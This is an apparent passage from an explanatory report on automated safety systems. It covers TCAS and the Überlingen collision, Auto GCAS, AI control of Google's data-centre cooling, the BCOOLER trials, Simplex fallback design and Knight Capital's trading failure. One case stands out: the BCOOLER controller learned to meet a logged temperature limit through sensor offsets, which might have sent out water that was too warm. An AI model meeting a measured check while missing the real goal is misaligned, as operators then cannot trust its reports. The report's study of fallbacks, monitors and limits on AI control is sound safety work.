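| 36 | As he finishes, TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory. The captain replies that the air traffic controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The Zurich controller repeats his instruction. He then describes the Boeing as ahead to the right, when it is ahead to the left. |
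| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing, and its crew comply. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The Zurich controller, busy with the Airbus, does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev. Both aircraft are descending, less than 100 feet apart in altitude. |
| 0 | They collide at 34,890 feet. |

The copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no assigned role on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots.

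The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the Zurich controller. Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had given it precedence. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the aircraft would have missed each other by roughly that distance. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended.

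TCAS could in principle have recovered by reversing both advisories, so that the Boeing climbed and the Tupolev continued down. The version on board, 7.0, allowed a reversal only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. The reversal also had to be expected to give more separation than the original advisories, and the aircraft told to climb had to be more than 100 feet above the other already. These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS. The 100-foot condition was not met at Überlingen because the two aircraft were descending almost level with each other.

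Monitoring in Europe found other cases of this kind. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes TCAS failing to reverse its instructions when converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other, which could happen if one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. Version 7.1 improves the reversal logic for such vertical chases, according to the FAA, so in effect the designers stopped relying on both crews to comply.

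### Conflicting rules

Before the accident, a technical annex from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory. But ICAO's operating procedures, where a pilot would more naturally look, preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but ranked visual lookout and air traffic control instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that air traffic control took priority.

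The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to resolution advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and it told investigators that the pilots had never received a TCAS alert in service.

A near miss over Japan had exposed the same gap 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were on crossing paths near Yaizu. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a trainee air traffic controller meant to send the DC-10 down but gave the wrong instruction, and the 747 began to descend. TCAS then issued "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10, but the 747's crew kept descending, so both aircraft were descending at once. Fullbrook (2002) reported that they came within 10 metres of each other. The 747 crew's last-moment avoiding action injured 100 people on board, according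 to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*.

Japanese investigators wanted ICAO to give TCAS precedence over air traffic control. When Fullbrook reported their request, the Überlingen collision had already happened.

### The rule after Überlingen

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory regardless of what an air traffic controller told them before, during or after it. According to OPSGROUP, an aviation members' group, ICAO now requires this unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall.

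The BFU later added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. This rule matters even when a crew has good reason not to comply. A crew told to climb when their aircraft can't go any higher may have to stay level, but if they descend, they may fly into the path of the other aircraft, whose crew is following the matching advisory to descend.

FAA guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, also let a crew disregard an advisory if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. This exception is risky at night. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing, but BFU concluded that neither crew could judge the other aircraft's altitude or path by eye until it was too late.

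ICAO already had a rule for air traffic controllers in 2002. Once a pilot reported a resolution advisory, the controller could pass on information about other traffic but could not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller's responsibility for separating the affected aircraft ended earlier, as soon as an aircraft left its clearance to follow the advisory. It resumed when the controller acknowledged a report that the aircraft was back on its clearance or, if the aircraft was still returning, when the crew acknowledged a new clearance from the controller.

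The weakness of this handover is that the air traffic controller's responsibility can end without the controller knowing. The Boeing began its TCAS descent about 35 seconds before the collision, but its crew reported it more than 20 seconds later. Before they did, the Zurich controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to send TCAS advisories to air traffic control.

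Giving TCAS precedence is sensible partly because TCAS had better information in this collision. The Zurich controller's screen did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision, and he did not know what either crew had heard from TCAS. More generally, TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when ordinary separation has already broken down, so it would be of little use if it had to give way to an instruction from the system that had just failed.

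The argument against an absolute rule is that pilots may have information that TCAS lacks. The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but argued that in practice the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. That is convincing for two TCAS-equipped aircraft at cruising altitude, but less so when a third aircraft with no working transponder is in the way.

### How often pilots comply

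Pilots often fail to follow the rule. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, describes a study of radar data from nine million flight hours by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Crews followed 38% of resolution advisories. In 58% of cases they flew the opposite way or did not follow the advisory. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, gives a figure of 34% for opposite manoeuvres alone.

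Crews were following a much higher share of advisories 12 seconds after they were issued, which suggests that many of the failures were slow responses. But according to FlightGlobal, compliance with instructions to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen, never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and opposite reactions reached 22%.

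Coordination makes these failures worse, because it works best when both crews comply. If two crews respond independently at the overall rates, both follow TCAS in about 14% of encounters (0.38²). In about 26% (2 × 0.38 × 0.34), one crew follows TCAS while the other flies the opposite way, as at Überlingen. The true figure for dangerous encounters is probably lower, since many advisories require only a small change and pilots may react better when they can see the threat. EUROCONTROL said that its study was not well suited to measuring the effect on safety.

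The result also depends on how researchers define compliance. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports test runs in which pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. *TCAS RA not followed* (Blajev and Drozdowski) cites an estimate that, even with imperfect compliance, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five.

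*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* leaves the reasons for non-compliance to separate research. One known reason is conflict between the advisory and air traffic control's instructions, which the rule was supposed to settle. Near Bern in June 2011, a crew began to follow a resolution advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

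### Letting the autopilot comply

Airbus addresses slow and mistaken responses by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. 50SkyShades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist* reports that the A380 and A350 enter the required climb or descent without any action by the pilot. The aircraft therefore complies even if the pilot freezes or hesitates, which on other aircraft would leave the advisory unfollowed. To disobey the advisory, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot. A second function, which Airbus calls TCAS Alert Prevention, reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

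In Pritchett and Fleming's tests, automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with *crossing climbs*, in which the aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because their aircraft seemed to be heading towards the other one. If so, the automation removes slow reactions but not distrust, and a pilot who takes over halfway through a crossing climb could end up at the other aircraft's altitude.

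### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system of the type Inagaki described, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain, as *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explained shortly before the system's introduction. If the pilot does not respond to its warning, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-G climb and then returns control, according to Air Combat Command.

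The system has three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. **Do not interfere**, or "do not impede". Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without unwanted activations.
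3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the last priority, even though it is the system's purpose. The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. A system that kept interrupting them would make the aircraft less useful, and pilots would probably switch the system off.

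Because of this ordering, Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre can still clear the ground. By then, a pilot who intended to pull up should already have done so. An aircraft descending at 150 metres a second loses that much height with each second of delay, which leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, which protects against a false activation, but a disoriented pilot might also override one that was needed.

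The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may include one later rescue.

Auto GCAS has an easier problem than TCAS in one respect, because the ground does not manoeuvre and no second crew has to cooperate. An airliner also has less freedom than a fighter to wait and then pull up hard, as the injuries on the Japanese 747 showed.

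### The Washington collision and the low-altitude limit

TCAS has strict limits on its instructions at low altitude, because an instruction to descend could fly the aircraft into the ground and because aircraft near an airport are often close together for legitimate reasons. Below 1,450 feet, it could not call for a faster descent. According to the Tupolev's manual, it issued no resolution advisories below 900 feet when the aircraft was descending or below 1,100 feet when it was climbing.

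On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Preliminary data put the collision at about 300 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair*. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because the jet was too low. By the time the jet's crew could react, they had about one second left.

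Several other protections had failed first. The helicopter was above the maximum altitude for its route. Its crew believed they could see the jet, and a blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

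One collision doesn't show that the limit is too high. Lowering it would prevent some missed alerts but cause more false alarms at an altitude where pilots have little room to recover from a wrong manoeuvre. The investigators examined a way to reduce the risk using ACAS X, the family of systems that succeeds TCAS, without changing the limit for existing aircraft. TCAS applies fixed rules and thresholds. For ACAS X, engineers calculate in advance an expected penalty for each possible advisory in a very large number of situations, weighing collisions against unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the advisory with the lowest penalty.

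ACAS Xr is the version of ACAS X for helicopters. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) presents simulations in which fitting a developmental ACAS Xr to the helicopter cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50%, with the jet's altitude limits unchanged. It would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, according to Niles in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. But ACAS Xr is still under development. As of April 2025, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) listed only the airliner versions of ACAS X as approved for European airspace.

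The NTSB addressed recommendations on ACAS Xr to the FAA and to RTCA, a US body that writes aviation equipment standards. ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast, was at the top of the NTSB's list, according to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*. The jet did not have it, and in any case the helicopter's broadcasting equipment was not working. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, counts 50 recommendations in all, while AVweb counts 33. The recommendations include upgrades to existing TCAS units, time limits for air traffic supervisors and helicopter routes with guaranteed vertical separation from approach paths. The FAA has permanently closed the route the Black Hawk was using, which keeps helicopters out of the jets' way there without relying on an alert.

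## Google's data-centre cooling and an AI controller with fixed limits

In August 2018, Google announced that an AI system that had previously only advised operators was now directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. The system changes settings every five minutes in ordinary operation to save electricity, whereas MCAS, TCAS and Auto GCAS intervene only in unusual or dangerous conditions. Operators set the AI system's limits and can return the plant to an older rule-based controller at any time.

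### From advice to direct control

A data centre's servers produce heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. The best setting for each machine depends on the others and on the weather, so engineers can't easily capture it in a formula. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind that learned from past readings from thousands of sensors. The data included temperatures, power, pump speeds and *setpoints*, the target values that ordinary controllers maintain, such as the room temperature set on a thermostat.

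An ensemble of neural networks, meaning several networks that make the same prediction, forecast the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

**PUE = energy for the whole building / energy for its computers**

Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend a saving that would break an operating limit. Data-centre managers then decided whether to follow the recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

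Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, which reduced the PUE overhead (the amount by which PUE exceeds 1) by 15%. In a hypothetical building with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% reduction in overhead would lower PUE to 1.102 and total energy use by about 1.6%.

The push for direct control came partly from the operators. They had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described the system that followed:

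1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects a snapshot from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software selects the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfies the safety constraints.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions and carries them out.

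The AI system controlled equipment including fans and ventilation, according to MIT Technology Review. Gamble and Gao do not list the setpoints or the range allowed for each.

### Google's eight safeguards

Two of the safeguards work before a command reaches the plant. The software estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. It also checks the chosen actions against a list of constraints that the operators defined.

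The local control system then checks the commands against its own constraints. This second check runs outside the AI, like the fixed code between the AI and the motor at the waterworks, so it can stop a bad command even if the cloud software has a fault. It protects less well against a wrong limit that someone has copied into both lists.

While the AI is in control, the plant and the cloud stay in constant communication, presumably so that the plant can tell when commands stop arriving. The AI is also monitored continuously for broken constraints, and if it breaks one, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

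The switch between controllers has to be smooth, because a sudden change of settings can disturb the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes one way to do this while the plant is running. The incoming controller first receives live data and computes commands that the system does not use. Once its output has settled, the system turns the old controller off and the new one on.

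The operators can leave AI control whenever they like, and their commands override the AI's. The plant then returns to the rules and heuristics that ran it before. It is therefore clear whose commands take precedence, which it was not at Überlingen. The operators also still have a working plant after they leave AI control, whereas the Ethiopian Airlines crew had only a hand wheel left after they stopped MCAS.

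Google measured the savings in kilowatts per ton of cooling. The improvement over historical performance rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more data. These are the company's own figures from 2018, and a comparison with past performance can't fully separate the AI's contribution from other changes at the sites.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

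Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better-controlled test with Trane, which supplies building management systems. Their controller, BCOOLER, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google, say its core algorithm is similar to BCOOLER's.

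One site was a university campus. The other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In both, chillers cooled the water that circulated through the buildings and transferred its heat to a second water loop, which carried it to cooling towers outside. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it supplies the chillers with colder water, so they use less. BCOOLER saved energy partly by finding a better balance between the two.

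At one of the sites, the settings included the following.

| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Chiller water temperature | 40–52°F (about 4–11°C) |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40–100°F |
| Flow to the cooling towers | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Pressure difference in the chilled water | 12.5–20 psi |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Pumps running on each water loop | 1 to 3 |

Within these ranges, 59 further constraints limited which actions BCOOLER could take, and the software could enforce these exactly. Another 24, such as a maximum water temperature, limited the sensor readings after an action, so enforcing them depended on a forecast.

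At each step, BCOOLER generated up to about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings that each combination would produce over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, BCOOLER kept a combination only if

**μ + σ ≤ u**

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6. If σ is 0.3, the result is 44.9 and the combination stays. If σ is 0.6, the result is 45.2 and BCOOLER discards it. The evidence threshold thus becomes stricter when the networks disagree.

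BCOOLER normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead favoured uncertain options that might turn out well. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 of these experiments a day. They were needed because the old controller had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about the effects of other settings. The experiments still had to pass the constraint filter, so the extra risk was mostly wasted energy.

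Luo and colleagues withheld one decision from the learned model, which was how many chillers to run. They used fixed rules instead because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, while the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The old controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could act only after an operator flipped a switch. The old controller took over again if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permissible action. Trane and the AI team could each disable BCOOLER, but only Trane could switch it back on. This asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken restart could do more harm than a mistaken stop, which wastes some electricity.

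To measure the savings, the team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site, and it kept within the constraints about as often as the old controller. Trane's controller had been tuned before the trials, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant.

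The trials are better evidence of energy savings than Google's before-and-after figures, but weaker evidence of safety. Both took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and three months is too short to reveal rare failures. In 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still described the evidence for this kind of control in commercial cooling as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

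### The Simplex architecture

Nobody can check every command that a large neural network might issue. In the 1990s, computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, which makes such a check unnecessary for safety. A complex controller runs the plant while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor hands control to the simple controller before the plant reaches an unrecoverable state.

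Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and verified code checks that the result is in order and that no items have changed. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list again, so the output is always correct.

A physical plant is harder because its controller can't run a command, inspect the result and start again. But the monitor only has to check that the simple controller could still handle the plant after a command, not that the command is the best one. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

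The *recoverable set* contains every state of the plant from which the simple controller can keep it safe from then on. A state can be safe now and still lie outside the set, as when a car is undamaged but heading for a wall too fast to brake in time.

### A worked example

Suppose a server room must stay at or below 32°C. With the least cooling that the AI can command, the room warms by 0.5°C a minute. The fallback needs four minutes to restore full cooling, and the room keeps warming at the same rate until then. Let L be the temperature limit, r the rate of warming and f the time the fallback needs. The fallback can recover from temperature T if

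T + r × f ≤ L

Here, T + 0.5 × 4 must be at most 32, so the recoverable set is every temperature up to 30°C.

The monitor must act earlier than that, because it doesn't watch continuously. If d is the time between checks, the AI may keep control only while

**T ≤ L − r × (d + f)**

With a check every five minutes, the threshold is 32 − 0.5 × 9 = 27.5°C. If the temperature is just below 27.5°C at one check, it can reach 30°C by the next and 32°C before the fallback takes effect. With a check every 30 seconds, the threshold rises to 29.75°C. More frequent checks therefore give the AI another 2.25°C of operating range without reducing safety.

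Whether a room is in the recoverable set depends on the state of its chillers as well as its temperature. If a chiller that has just stopped can't restart for two hours, a room at 25°C with its chillers off may be outside the set, while a room at 29°C with all of them running is inside it. The time the fallback needs is also easy to overlook. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

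Like Simplex, Google's controller and BCOOLER have a simple fallback and independent checks. But a Simplex monitor switches while recovery is still certain, whereas Gamble and Gao describe a switch to a neutral state when the AI violates a constraint, and BCOOLER was removed from control after exceeding one by too much. Switching after a violation is safe only if the constraint is set well short of the point of damage. Sha and colleagues call the distance between normal operation and damage the safety margin. A comfort limit in a shopping centre probably has a wide margin, but a pressure limit on an old pipe may not.

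### When the model or the sensor is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are correct. Suppose new servers produce more heat than the old ones, so that the room can warm by 0.8°C a minute. With checks every five minutes and the threshold still at 27.5°C, the temperature can reach 27.5 + 0.8 × 9 = 34.7°C before the fallback takes effect, so the room can overheat even when the monitor and the fallback both work as designed.

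A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If it reads 1.5°C too low, the room is at 29°C when the monitor registers 27.5°C. Even at the original rate of warming, the room can then reach 33.5°C. A second check that uses the same sensor will have the same error, which is why the redesigned MCAS compares two sensors.

Luo and colleagues ran into both kinds of problem. Their early networks predicted energy use well but made no use of the proposed settings, because those settings had barely changed in the old records. Such a model can score well on past data and still be useless for choosing an action. The team caught the error by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

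Sensors also drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which BCOOLER used to check a 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, but that depends on the main sensor being accurate. If it was faulty, BCOOLER was sending out water that was too warm while the logged temperature met the limit. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor would also have made the learned correction wrong immediately.

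An engineer can allow for these errors by assuming the worst case. If the room warms by 0.8°C a minute and the sensor may read 1.5°C low, the threshold becomes 32 − 1.5 − 0.8 × 9 = 23.3°C. The AI would then never be in control of a room that normally runs at 24°C. Checking every 30 seconds would raise the threshold to 26.9°C, allowing the AI to control the room at its normal temperature and recover some of the savings lost to the cautious limit.

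### The 2025 guidance on industrial AI

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the UK and the US published voluntary advice for critical infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems.

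The agencies' guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of such equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and the risk of delays. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger human intervention. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

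The agencies want operators to define performance and safety thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell where a command came from. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and keep up their manual skills, as Bainbridge advised in 1983.

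Google's 2018 design meets much of this advice but fits two parts of it poorly. The controller sends commands every five minutes, so human approval of every action would mean 288 approvals a day and would bring back the work that led the operators to ask for automation. Involving people only when a threshold is crossed is more realistic, provided that the fallback can control the plant until someone responds. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of a plant without giving outside systems persistent access to it. A cloud controller needs inbound access to return its commands, and an attacker might use that access.

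Most of the established and potential uses of AI that CISA lists give it less authority than Google did. In these uses, models detect faults, predict when equipment will need maintenance or advise operators. Small pre-trained models that run on some modern industrial controllers come closest to direct control, with tasks such as balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state.

### What tight limits cost

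Google deliberately kept its AI to a narrower operating range than it could have, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings. The difference between the 40% savings reported in 2016 and the 30% reported in 2018 doesn't measure that loss, because the two figures have different baselines. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Utah later applied a similar form of staged authority to prescriptions.

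Suppose a site spends $1 million a year on cooling, and looser limits would raise the AI's savings from 20% to 25%, or by $50,000 a year. If overheating would cost $5 million, the looser limits are worthwhile only if they add less than 1 percentage point ($50,000 / $5 million) to the yearly probability of overheating. A three-month trial without an incident can't establish a risk that small. A tested fallback and a well-measured recoverable set can provide better grounds for loosening the limits, because they don't depend on waiting for rare accidents.

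Some limits reduce savings and remove almost no risk. During the building trials, BCOOLER's constraints sometimes conflicted, leaving it no permissible action. At other times, the old controller took actions that those constraints forbade. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and some were stricter than their practice. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax those limits. If a plant has long operated safely at a setting, forbidding the AI to use it needs a specific reason, such as how quickly the AI might switch to it or which other settings the AI might combine with it.

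The case for tight limits is strongest on hot days with heavy loads. BCOOLER's percentage savings were smallest then, because the equipment was already near full capacity and the controller had few choices. The fallback also has less spare cooling to use, so the range of conditions it can recover from is probably smaller. A rule that narrows the AI's range as the load rises would give up relatively little saving per unit of energy when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

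## Knight Capital and the cancelling of mistaken trades

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the order software of Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, made it buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had asked for. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. In Google's data centres, by contrast, a local system checks the AI's commands against fixed limits before carrying them out. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) later cancelled trades in only six of about 150 affected stocks, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

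### One server in eight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, took each incoming order (the parent order) and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, reconstructs what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

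NYSE was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight rewrote part of the router to participate. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

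Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

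While looking for the cause, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too. Returning to the previous version of a program is a common fallback, but it is safe only if that version can handle the inputs now arriving. Knight also had no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

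### Warnings and limits that stopped nothing

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the people who received them generally did not read them.

Knight also had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It did not cover orders for the day's first auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. Even if it had covered them, it would have limited the price of each order but not the number of orders. Boeing made a similar mistake when it limited each MCAS command but not the total of all the commands.

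The $2 million limit applied to an account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they all passed through this account at that rate, it exceeded its limit in less than a second and ended at more than 3,000 times that amount.

When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in the account on a screen that showed them after each trade. The screen did not show the account's limits, which staff had to remember. It gave no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The limit could work only if someone noticed the breach, identified the program responsible and got it stopped, while the router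 was making about 1,500 trades a second. A limit that exists only as an instruction to an AI agent has the same weakness.

Knight knew how to build a working limit, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses became too large. An automatic stop on the router would sometimes have blocked legitimate customer orders, but the threshold formula from the waterworks shows that this should have counted for little. Suppose that a needless stop costs $1 million in lost business and a missed fault costs $460 million. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 / (1 + 460), or about 0.2%.

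### Limits before a trade

Knight was already under a legal duty to connect its limits to its orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers every broker that can send orders directly to an exchange. The broker's systems must block two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
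- orders that are erroneous because their price or size is out of range, or because they appear to duplicate earlier ones

The rule lets the broker choose the figures, which must be "appropriate". At least once a year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

A capital limit works only if it includes orders that have gone out but not yet traded. The check before each new order is

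**current position + outstanding orders + new order ≤ limit**

The SEC found that Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups did not account for outstanding orders. Suppose a group has a limit of $2 million, holds $1.5 million of shares and has $0.4 million of orders outstanding. A new order for $0.2 million would bring the total to $2.1 million, so the system must reject it. A check that left out the outstanding orders would count only $1.7 million and let the new order through.

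A second check, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, would have caught Power Peg sooner. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the child orders for that customer, filled or still open, should never add up to more than 500. Knight had no such control. The comparison requires no judgement about what a normal position looks like, and it would have stopped the faulty server as soon as that server filled its first parent order.

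The broker has to control these limits itself. SEC staff explained an exception in 2014, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. A broker may assign specific regulatory controls to a client by contract only if the client is also a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The exception does not cover the credit and capital limits, so a client can't raise its own.

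The rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection, so a broker whose customer lets an AI agent place orders must check those orders as it would check the customer's own. The checks would stop an agent that repeats an order a thousand times, but not one that makes a series of foolish purchases of ordinary size, each within the customer's credit.

Knight's reviews missed the risk from the router because they mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An accident in October 2011 could have prompted that question. A Knight trading desk went on quoting prices from test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013)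 announced that Knight had paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, the first case the agency had brought under the rule.

### Price bands and halts

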